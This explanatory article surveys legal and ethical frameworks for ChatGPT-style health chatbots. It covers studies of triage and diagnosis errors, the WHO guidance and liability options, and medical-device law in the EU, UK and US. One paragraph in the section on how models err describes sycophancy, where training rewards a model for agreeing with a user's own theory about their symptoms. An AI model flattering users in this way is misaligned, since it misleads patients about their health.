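# Legal and ethical frameworks for ChatGPT-style systems in medicine: what has been proposed and what can be enforced

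## Health chatbots, their errors and the kinds of rule that apply

A health chatbot is a program that answers questions about health, or helps with clinical work, in ordinary language. The term covers both products built for medicine and general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people may also ask about health. Most current ones run on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, scholars, regulators, legislators and courts have been working out which existing rules apply to these products and what new ones to write.

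Using chatbots for health advice is already common. According to Rock Health's *Doctor Who?*, a newsletter on the digital health business, 32% of US adults have used an AI chatbot for health information, twice the share of a year earlier. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reported in July that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for health advice each week.

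People use these systems in three settings, which the law treats differently. A member of the public may ask a general-purpose chatbot at home, with no clinician involved. A patient may use a chatbot supplied by a clinic, insurer or other provider, sometimes with doctors supervising it. A clinician may use one at work to draft a note or suggest a diagnosis, which makes it a form of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or suggestions for a decision about a patient. The same foundation model, a general model on which other companies build products, can be used in all three.

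### How language models err

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Training sets the numbers inside the model so that its predictions fit the training text. Developers then adjust the model further, partly towards the kind of answer that human raters prefer.

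That basic procedure does not check sentences against facts. If a wrong drug dose is a likely continuation, the model produces it in the same assured prose as a right one. Many products now let the model search the web or work through a problem before replying, which helps, but readers still cannot tell good answers from bad by their style. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient would write them. The physicians' scores for accuracy, completeness and potential harm differed clearly between the three chatbots, but the laypeople, a small and young group, liked them all about equally. Asking a chatbot how sure it is does not help much either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases. Of their confidence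 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 answers that assigned an emergency too low a level of urgency.

The same question can also draw different advice on different days, because the software usually chooses among the likely fragments partly at random. A small change in wording can shift the probabilities too. Reducing the randomness makes answers more repeatable but does not make them correct. A Japanese study, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that a model set up this way still under-triaged urgent cases, meaning that it told people to seek less urgent care than they needed. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) lists the hidden instructions, tools and safeguards that may differ between ChatGPT, its health section and the programming interface (API) that most researchers use to reach the same model, so a test of one is weak evidence about the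 others.

The third weakness is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Raters tend to like agreement, so training can reward it. The model also continues from text that includes the user's own theory, so someone who asks whether a headache could just be stress makes the model more likely to agree that it could.

### What the tests found

Language models do best when they work alone on a well-documented case. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model play a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and which tests to order. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exchanges. The diagnostician starts with little information and has to request the rest, at a realistic price for each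 step. A program called the Gatekeeper supplies the findings, inventing plausible results for tests that the original case never mentioned, and another program grades the final diagnosis.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 83% of these cases right, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The comparison somewhat favors the system. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relayed TechCrunch's objection that the doctors were internists and generalists, whereas a real hospital would hand cases this hard to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients; Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth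 Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In April, researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had reported, also in *Science*, that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors on material that included real emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Together, these results make it hard to argue any longer that the best models lack the medical knowledge.

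The evidence on triage, deciding how soon someone needs care, is more troubling and more disputed than the evidence on naming the disease. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later, when it ran on a model labelled "gpt-5-mini thinking" (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. They submitted each of the 60 texts 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion on the symptoms. In each of its 960 replies, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48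 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels beforehand.

Of the 64 replies to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) recommended the 24-to-48-hour appointment. This figure is based on only four texts about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. One asthma reply named a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing and then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The team found no under-triage in 128 replies on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. For minor complaints, 83 of 128 replies sent people to a doctor they did not need.

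Two other results have received less attention. In borderline cases, adding a friend's or relative's opinion raised the share of replies with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of the changed replies stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The banner directing users to a suicide crisis line also appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 replies when the text included only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the text also included normal laboratory results.

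Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam. The prompt demanded a letter from A to D and forbade the chatbot to rely on a follow-up question, which is not how people use one. They ran the basic version of all 60 texts through six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency texts the rate of under-triage moved with the format:

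| Form of the question and answer | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, word for word | 17% |
| Patient's own words, answered in prose | 50% |
| Patient's own words, answered with one letter | 21% |

The prose "misses" were less alarming than a 50% rate makes them sound. All were classified at the 24-to-48-hour level, but the typical reply told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. A clinician who reviewed two such replies judged both safe and did not think the asthma case was a clear emergency, although the original study had treated it as one.

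This retest casts serious doubt on the 52% as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is free of the problem, because OpenAI did not offer the product in the researchers' region and they tested models through the API instead. They also did not examine the crisis banner. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which tested later models on respiratory questions in November 2026, still found under-triage in 4.7% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. For high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively.

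### Why good models give people poor results

In all of these triage tests, researchers wrote the questions and graded the replies. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) instead had members of the public consult the models themselves, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two of ten everyday scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. For each scenario, they named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors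 had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a condition, with the control group having 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant one.

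The transcripts show that information was lost at two stages. The first was the conversation itself. Each model named a relevant condition in more than 90% of its answers when working alone, but that share fell to between 66% and 73% in conversation with participants, largely because people did not know which symptoms mattered. Of 30 conversations that the team read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and more came out later in just seven of those, whereas a doctor would have asked for it. The second stage was between the conversation and the decision. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at keeping the right ones. The models' inconsistency made things worse. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar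 messages; one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The team also tried two cheaper tests, and neither predicted how people fared. One used scores on medical exam questions. In the other, a second language model played the patient, and the two models named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but the scenarios on which simulated patients did well were unrelated to those on which real ones did. This is a reason for caution about any result obtained with a simulated partner, including Microsoft's Gatekeeper. Professional training does not guarantee better results either. Bean and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

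The participants were acting out an illness they did not have, and the three models are now old. Newer models sometimes question the patient themselves. In the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the prose answers included at least one direct question. Such questions may well close part of the gap. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would mean better results with real users, and the later triage tests cannot settle this because they did not involve real users.

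### Four questions for any rule

A rule for health chatbots must first settle who is responsible for errors, which is not obvious when an error arises between a person and a machine. Those responsible could include the developer of the foundation model, the company that built a product on it, the hospital that supplied the product and the clinician who relied on it. The patient may also have left out an important symptom. Malpractice law covers careless clinicians, while product liability makes manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products, in some forms without proof of carelessness. Courts are only beginning to decide how either kind of law applies to chatbots. Rock Health describes one such case, in which a Florida man sued OpenAI over advice to "wait it out" when he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung.

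HIPAA, the main health privacy law in the United States, binds health care providers, insurers, clearing houses and the contractors who handle data for them. Its protection therefore depends on who holds the information. A blood test result in a hospital's records falls under HIPAA, but the copy that a patient pastes into a consumer chatbot generally does not.

Rules also differ in what they require patients to be told. Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is an AI system, though perhaps not how often it errs, while someone who receives a message from a clinic may not know that a language model drafted it. Disclosure also has limits as a safeguard. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a product that gives health guidance works as a triage tool for its users even if a disclaimer says it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

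A general-purpose chatbot can fall partly under several authorities without any of them being clearly responsible for it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before release, like a medical device. However, whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose its maker states or indicates for it. Medical licensing boards may have jurisdiction when software diagnoses or treats people, and consumer protection agencies may have it when a company misdescribes what it sells.

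### Enforceable rules and soft law

A written answer to these questions may not bind anyone. An enforceable rule names who must comply, states a duty that an outsider can check, and gives someone the power to impose a consequence for breach. That power may belong to an agency, a licensing board or a prosecutor. It may also belong to the injured person if a statute contains a private right of action, which lets people sue without waiting for the state to act.

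HIPAA's rule on data breaches can be enforced because it sets a specific duty and has an enforcer. A hospital that discovers a breach of unsecured patient records must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at the latest. The Office for Civil Rights in the US Department of Health and Human Services enforces the duty and can impose financial penalties. An inspector cannot check compliance with a duty to "be transparent" if the rule doesn't state what to disclose, and compliance with a precise duty depends on goodwill if nobody enforces it.

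Soft law consists of guidance, codes and recommendations that no court or agency can enforce directly. In its 2024 guidance on large AI models in health, the World Health Organization recommended that governments require independent audits of these models after they are released on a large scale. A government that ignores this recommendation faces no penalty, and developers have no legal duty to follow it unless a government makes it law. Soft law can still gain force indirectly. A hospital can write a recommendation into its contract with a supplier, and a court may treat a widely accepted code as evidence of what a careful clinician or company would have done.

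## Ethical frameworks: the 2023 papers and the World Health Organization's guidance

Academics published the first frameworks for using ChatGPT in medicine within months of its release. These frameworks were not legally binding, and they now matter mainly as history because they describe models that developers have since replaced. In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a much longer document, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which governments can still use as a starting point for legislation.

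### Harrer's framework

*Attention is not all you need* (Harrer, 2023), published in *eBioMedicine* in April, proposed a framework for the use, design and governance of language models in medicine. The Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre in Melbourne, where Harrer worked, presented it as the first comprehensive framework of its kind in *New paper introduces ethics framework for use of generative AI in healthcare*.

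Harrer wrote that language models can repeat misinformation from their training data with no warning to the user, and that their answers are inconsistent. Harrer therefore concluded that a person must check what goes into a model and what comes out, and that models should assist clinicians and not replace them.

Harrer's prediction that larger models and more training data would amplify the shortcomings has held up poorly. Later systems have outscored doctors on difficult diagnoses, though they were not just larger. The point about warning the user has held up better, as the overconfident answers in the psychiatric triage test show.

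The paper discusses six themes: accountability, fairness, data privacy and selection, transparency, explainability, and a system's alignment with declared values and purpose. Its central table uses a slightly different list, the six principles for AI in health that WHO issued in 2021. Harrer lists ways a language model could breach each principle, then sets out remedies for the whole set.

Most of the remedies concern design and so fall on developers, who would declare a system's purpose before starting work, disclose the sources of all training and validation data, label AI-generated content, and build in regular measures of performance and use. Once a system was in use, people would keep auditing its output, and clinicians and patients would learn about its limits. For governance, Harrer wanted ethics committees "with executive decision powers" to take part in designing, releasing and auditing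 products. Developers would also test new applications in a secure environment known as a sandbox.

Harrer presented many of the design duties "as a matter of regulatory approval", so a regulator was meant to impose them. The framework does not identify that regulator, the law it would use or the penalty for a company that refused. The ethics committees are an even weaker safeguard if the company appoints their members. WHO later cited a company whose ethics staff had recommended halting the release of a model, then changed their documents and played down the risks they had recorded.

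### The four kinds of ethics

In August 2023, the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published *Ethical Considerations of Using ChatGPT in Health Care*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues at Sichuan University in China and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. They offered a different classification, which divided 13 problems among legal, humanistic, algorithmic and informational ethics. They named three parties that would have to act: society and government, health care departments, and AI companies.

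| Kind of ethics | Problems | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Responsibility for harm; privacy; licensing and regulation | Lawmakers allocate liability; health organizations secure data and obtain consent; regulators assess particular uses |
| Humanistic | Compassionate care; the doctor–patient relationship; integrity | Clinicians disclose the use of AI and keep attending to patients' emotional needs |
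| Algorithmic | Bias from a model's design; division of responsibility; transparency; validation | OpenAI justifies its design choices; clinicians compare output with clinical guidelines |
| Informational | Bias from training data; validity; effectiveness | Developers use data annotated by clinical experts and keep it current; clinicians do not rely on the answers too heavily |

The last two rows overlap, but they are separate because better data would solve only one of the two problems. A model can treat some patients worse because its training data underrepresent them, or because of a choice its designers made, which can happen even if the data are sound.

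Wang and colleagues reasoned that because software is not a legal person, a human or an organization must bear legal responsibility. They asked whether that should be the patient, the hospital or OpenAI. OpenAI's terms at the time disclaimed responsibility for ChatGPT's text, which seemed to leave the user fully responsible. The company had also published rules on prohibited uses, but nothing made them mandatory.

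They set out their own division of responsibility under algorithmic ethics. Patients are responsible for asking appropriate questions, clinicians for the decisions they base on the output, and OpenAI for the system's design and operation. This works tolerably well in a clinic. At home, no clinician makes the final decision, and the patient's share of responsibility seems too large, given how often people in the trial by Bean and colleagues left out important symptoms.

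Neither paper contains a draft rule. Wang and colleagues wrote that regulators "may need" to issue guidelines and that approval "may be required" for some uses, but did not choose between these options. Other academics also gave law little attention. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* classified 27 papers by their main ethical issue and found seven on bias and fairness but only four on accountability and legal questions. It also noted gaps in research on how to govern the models.

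### WHO's guidance: five uses and six principles

WHO's guidance covers "large multi-modal models", which can accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and produce several kinds of output. The term includes the large language models behind ChatGPT. The guidance contains over 40 recommendations, according to WHO's news release of 18 January 2024, which HIFA reproduced in *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024).

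WHO distinguished five areas of use. In diagnosis and clinical care, a model may suggest a rare disease or draft a reply to a patient, but clinicians may overlook its errors (automation bias) and gradually lose their own skills. Patients may consult a model directly, which exposes them to false statements and loss of privacy and may move care outside the health system. Models can also do clerical work, such as drafting notes after a visit. Medical and nursing schools can use them to simulate conversations with patients. In research and drug development, models can summarize data or help design drugs, but they may also invent references.

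The six principles date from WHO's 2021 guidance on AI in general:

- **Autonomy:** people remain in control of medical decisions and give valid consent to the use of their data.
- **Well-being and safety:** a product meets requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy in a well-defined use.
- **Transparency:** developers, clinicians, patients and regulators can understand the technology, each according to their capacity.
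- **Responsibility and accountability:** trained people use AI under suitable conditions, and those it harms can obtain redress.
- **Inclusiveness and equity:** AI is available in poorer countries too and does not encode bias against particular groups.
- **Sustainability:** AI fits the long-term needs of health systems, workplaces and the environment.

In 2021 WHO had seen no evidence that generative AI would come into wide use so soon. It still kept the principles and based the new recommendations on them. It also promised to update the text as the technology developed, but its web page on the subject, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, lists no later edition. In September 2026 WHO (2026) announced a report on a separate subject, the ethics review of AI-related health research.

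### Who has which duties

WHO improves on the 2023 papers mainly by dividing duties along what it calls the value chain. A *developer* trains the foundation model, a *provider* adapts it or builds it into a product, and a *deployer*, such as a hospital or health ministry, puts the product to use. One company can hold all three roles, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT Health directly to the public.

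WHO assigned each duty to whoever is best placed to carry it out. Only the developer can choose the training data or correct a flaw in the underlying model, which a hospital using it may not understand. WHO therefore asked developers to assess the privacy risks of their data, disclose what they trained on, involve patients and clinicians in the design, and search for failures before release, for example by having testers try to provoke them. It said large technology companies had lobbied in the European Union for oversight to focus on applications and leave the general models alone, and it rejected that argument.

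Providers and developers share the burden of proving that a health product works. WHO would regulate providers more heavily if they changed the model in ways that its developer could not control.

Deployers should not use a system in a setting they know is unsuitable, such as one where the population differs greatly from that in the training data. They should also warn users, and not in fine print, of known risks and of past errors that caused harm. Sometimes they may have to withdraw the product even if no law requires it. WHO added duties on price and language, since a chatbot that works well only in English is of little use to many patients it could otherwise help.

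Governments have the longest list of responsibilities. They are expected to pass laws, approve products, order audits, train health workers and use their power as buyers. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* describes them as having "the primary responsibility to set standards".

### The main recommendations

WHO recommended that governments, "as resources permit", assign an existing or new agency to assess and approve models and applications "intended for use in health care or medicine". A medical device or pharmaceutical agency could do this work, and companies would have to prove that their products met the legal requirements. The word "intended" leaves it unclear whether the recommendation covers a general-purpose chatbot whose maker makes no medical claims. WHO quoted a regulator who thought such a product was unlikely to count as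 a medical device, but it also reported the view, which Gilbert and colleagues had argued in 2023, that chatbots giving medical advice probably do count under European and US standards. WHO's experts made no recommendation on whether every foundation model should be assessed, or only the largest. They worried that strict standards for all models could entrench the biggest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

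A second recommendation concerns products that no regulator has approved. Hospitals in the United States were already piloting models that drafted replies to patients, and others were testing models for clinical decision support. WHO said that a disclaimer does not exempt such experiments from device law. It recommended limiting unapproved decision support to authorized clinical trials, but said governments could also set up sandboxes in which hospitals test products on real clinical work under supervision.

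WHO also wanted laws requiring impact assessments throughout a product's life, covering ethics, human rights, safety and data protection. An independent third party would audit the assessments before and after the product was introduced, and the results would be public. Human rights standards would apply even to products that a regulator classed as low risk. WHO was concerned that a system based only on risk categories could let an apparently harmless product escape examination.

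WHO goes further on audits after release, recommending that independent third parties be required to audit any model deployed on a large scale and publish the results, broken down by users' age, race, disability and similar characteristics. An auditor with legal powers could examine a product such as ChatGPT Health directly, which the researchers who retested its triage could not do. But WHO did not define "large scale", specify what access auditors would have, or say what should happen to a product that failed.

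Another recommendation could take effect without new legislation. A government that buys a model for its health service can make openness about training data, risk assessment and external audits a condition of the contract. WHO considered this especially important in countries without a relevant law or an agency able to enforce one. If the supplier broke these terms, the state could refuse payment or end the contract. The terms would not cover chatbots that people choose for themselves.

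### Compensation for harm

WHO considered injuries inevitable as use grew and expected companies to blame one another. A developer may say that the hospital misused the model, while the hospital blames the training data. Both the developer and the provider may argue that a regulator's approval shields them from liability. WHO recommended that governments establish liability along the whole value chain, so that an injured person can claim compensation even when blame is hard to assign. It discussed three ways to do this.

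The first is a *presumption of causality*, which WHO took from the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, but other legislatures can still adopt the mechanism. If the injured person shows that a company failed to meet a relevant obligation and that a causal link with the AI system's performance is likely, the court presumes that the failure caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. The patient does not have to explain what happened inside the model. The presumption depends on an existing obligation, so a claimant may have no breach to point to in a country whose only rules for chatbots are voluntary principles.

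*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. Developers, providers and deployers would be liable for harmful errors even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. WHO recognized that this might discourage the use of more sophisticated models, but thought it might also discourage companies from releasing them before anyone understood the risks. Patients would still need to know that a model had been used in their care.

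The third option is a no-fault compensation fund, like those some countries have for vaccine injuries. The fund pays the injured person without deciding who was to blame. This suits cases where a model behaved in a way that nobody in the chain could fully control. It does less to deter bad design, unless companies with worse records pay more into the fund. WHO advised governments to consider whether such funds were appropriate and how to finance them, but did not choose among the three options.

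### Accountability, from principle to statute

Each of these texts made the principle of accountability more specific, but none made it enforceable. In 2021, WHO called for human supervision and for ways to question a decision and obtain redress. Harrer applied this to language models and listed among the risks the lack of any mechanism for holding designers and providers accountable. Harrer's remedies were education, codes of conduct and, eventually, legal precedent. Several lawsuits were already under way, but those Harrer cited mainly concerned copyright, not injured patients. Wang and colleagues then identified the parties that might be responsible and assigned each a share of the responsibility. In 2024, WHO tied duties to stages of production and described legal tools for compensation.

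Suppose a legislature wanted to turn the result into law with this case in mind. A hospital offers patients a symptom chatbot that a start-up built on another company's model. A patient describes a worsening asthma attack, and the chatbot recommends an appointment within two days. The patient follows the advice and suffers serious harm.

The legislature would first have to decide whom the law binds. It could make the hospital pay and leave it to recover the money from its suppliers, or it could let the patient sue all three organizations. It would also have to decide whether the same law covers someone who asked ChatGPT the question at home. WHO warned that such a patient in the United States might recover nothing, because professional liability rules do not cover AI systems, and both product liability law and consumer protection law contain exceptions.

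Defining an error is difficult. In the ChatGPT Health tests, doctors disagreed about whether an asthma case of this kind was an emergency. A court might compare the chatbot with a competent doctor, the best available model or what the company promised, and a product could meet one of these standards but not another. The law would also need to settle what follows if the patient left out a symptom that the chatbot never asked about.

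A workable statute would also have to deal with proof, because the start-up may hold the record of the conversation and the company that supplied the model may have changed the model since. The statute would require someone to keep the records and the version history and to hand them over. The legislature would also have to decide whether a disclaimer or a regulator's approval counts as a defence, and who enforces the duty: an agency that can fine the companies, the patient through a private right of action, or both. WHO's text helps a legislature to see these choices but leaves nearly all of them open.

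### Are principles without sanctions worth having?

One argument for principles is that they can be published quickly. Harrer's paper appeared about five months after ChatGPT's release, and WHO's guidance appeared less than 14 months after it. Legislation usually takes longer, and the European Union had to revise its AI Act late in the drafting to account for general-purpose models. Principles can also address a problem before anyone knows which technical standard would solve it.

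WHO's guidance can also reach countries that have no rules of their own. WHO noted that regulators in low- and middle-income countries are already short of resources and overwhelmed by regulating medicines. A health ministry there can use the guidance's terms "developer", "provider" and "deployer" in a contract or a bill without working out the division of roles itself. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lists the guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI under the title *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. The listing makes the guidance easier to find but does not show that anyone follows it.

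Critics object that a principle changes little unless it specifies who must follow it and what the penalty is for breaking it, because a company can endorse it and carry on as before. Some of the best evidence for this comes from WHO itself, which described an index that rated ten leading developers of foundation models on 100 indicators of transparency. None came close to an adequate level. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld details of the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety. Large companies had also made voluntary commitments to the US government on testing and disclosure. WHO thought these might reduce some risks in the short term but were no alternative to government oversight, partly because each company could interpret them for itself.

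The objection applies most strongly to the 2023 papers, though Harrer at least shared the concern, calling the study "a plea for regulation" in an announcement carried by Oncology News, *New paper introduces ethics framework for use of Generative AI in healthcare*. WHO's guidance does name duty-holders, and some of its recommendations, such as published audits by independent third parties, are specific enough for outsiders to check. But WHO cannot enforce them, because only governments can empower an agency or a court to punish a breach. Its principles may therefore do the most good where someone else has leverage, such as a ministry that pays for the product or an accreditor that a hospital must satisfy. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has since issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, of which Harrer was a member.

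### Have governments adopted the guidance?

The limited evidence available suggests that governments have been slow to act. Stanciuc (July 2026) reported in *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* that nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region use AI in diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy to govern it. Hans Kluge, WHO's regional director, called this gap the defining challenge.

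These figures measure adoption imperfectly. AI diagnostics include programs that read scans, which raise different problems from chatbots. A country without a dedicated strategy may still have binding rules, as European Union members do under the EU's device and AI laws. A strategy may also itself be soft law. A national law that resembles a WHO recommendation may not derive from it. China's regulation on generative AI, which forbids "false and harmful" output and lets the state enforce the ban, took effect in August 2023. WHO published its guidance five months later and cited the Chinese regulation as an example.

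## The proposal to approve health chatbots as medical devices

The ethical frameworks left governments to write new rules. Stephen Gilbert, who studies medical device regulation at TU Dresden in Germany, and four co-authors argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that much of the necessary law already exists. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices". Device law is also enforceable, because a regulator can demand evidence from the manufacturer and act against products that lack it. However, it is difficult to decide which chatbots the law covers.

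### The argument of Gilbert and colleagues

The argument begins with the legal definition of a medical device, which in both the European Union and the United States includes hardware and software meant to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. In DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), a summary for a talk, Gilbert and colleagues reasoned that language models become devices once they "enter the realm of medical decision making".

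A company that sells a medical device must show that the device is safe and performs as intended. Gilbert and colleagues argued that the chatbots of 2023 could not meet this requirement. According to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), they saw no way to be certain of an answer's quality, consistency or supporting evidence. They knew of no language model that was explainable, predictable and correct, with low bias and verifiable output.

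The 2023 paper advised developers to state a specific purpose, match the development process to the level of risk, restrict what users can ask and what the model can reply, and manage quality throughout. It did not conclude that medicine should do without language models. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, add that the 2023 paper called for dedicated performance benchmarks, possibly with clinical trials, and for a clinician to make the final decision.

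The claim about what models can do is the most outdated part of the argument. Even with better models, a manufacturer has to provide evidence that its own product works for its stated purpose. A more serious problem is that the legal definition of a medical device depends on what the maker intends, and a company can say that its product is not intended for medical use.

### Intended use and the disclaimer

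The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gave the clearest official account of this test in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (March 2023). The agency said that a model directed only at general purposes is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model is likely to be a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose, or if its developer claims that it can serve one.

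Two products can therefore give the same answer to the same question but differ in legal status. Freyer and Gilbert's group examined an Android app called Health Tracker: BP Monitor, which had an estimated five million downloads or more by June 2024. Its "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4, the model then available in ChatGPT. Users chose among five cartoon doctors, each with a specialty, and spent credits to ask questions. When they first opened the app, they saw a disclaimer that it did not replace professional advice. The group concluded that the app was a medical device anyway, because it claimed a medical purpose. Under the MHRA's reading, GPT-4 was probably not a medical device when used in a general-purpose chatbot that made no such claims.

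The MHRA also warned companies that build medical chatbots on someone else's model. Device makers must document how their software was developed, and these companies may not have those records for the underlying model. The agency accepted that this could make compliance difficult but offered no exemption.

US law gives regulators more room to look past a disclaimer. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argued in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that this wording does not determine whether the product is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design, how it is distributed and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask about symptoms. Martin and Peile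 reasoned that if the company doesn't build in barriers against diagnosis, diagnosis is part of the design.

This reading of the law is plausible, but it would also cover search engines, because the companies that run them know that people look up symptoms. Few would call a search engine a medical device. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health because OpenAI built it for health questions and invites users to upload their records. But the FDA would still have to decide to act, and Martin and Peile wrote in May 2026 that it was leaving such chatbots unregulated.

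Disclaimers are also becoming rarer in chatbots' answers. EMARKETER reported on a study in which 26% of AI outputs on medical questions contained a warning in 2022 and 1% did in 2025. The researchers did not count simple advice to see a doctor as a warning. A company can thus keep a disclaimer in its terms or marketing, where it may help legally, while users seldom see one when they rely on an answer.

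### The US exclusion for clinical decision support

Some software with an openly medical purpose also falls outside US device law. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded clinical decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The examples below come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets those criteria. Software in the middle column must still meet the other three criteria.

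| Statutory criterion | Software that can qualify | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Uses a single blood glucose result from the patient's record | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Matches a patient's symptoms to a clinical guideline | Uses a CT scan to plan radiation treatment |
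| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| Lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently | Lists treatments with the guideline and patient data behind each | Raises an alarm for possible sepsis |

Critics complained that the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, added conditions with no basis in the statute. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that one of these critics now chairs the Senate's health committee. The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version of the new one on 29 January.

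According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the most notable change concerns recommendations to professionals. The FDA still considers software a device if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instead of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements. For instance, a program may suggest a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The same leniency covers predictions of a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not of a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

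A language model could still fail the requirement for independent review. The FDA recommends that the doctor receive a plain account of how the developers built and validated the software, what data they relied on, how it performed in clinical studies and what information about the patient is missing. A chatbot that cites a guideline supplies only part of this account if the model's developer keeps the training data secret. The exclusion does not cover emergencies, because the FDA assumes that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning. The agency also counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a chatbot that assesses a picture of a rash doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

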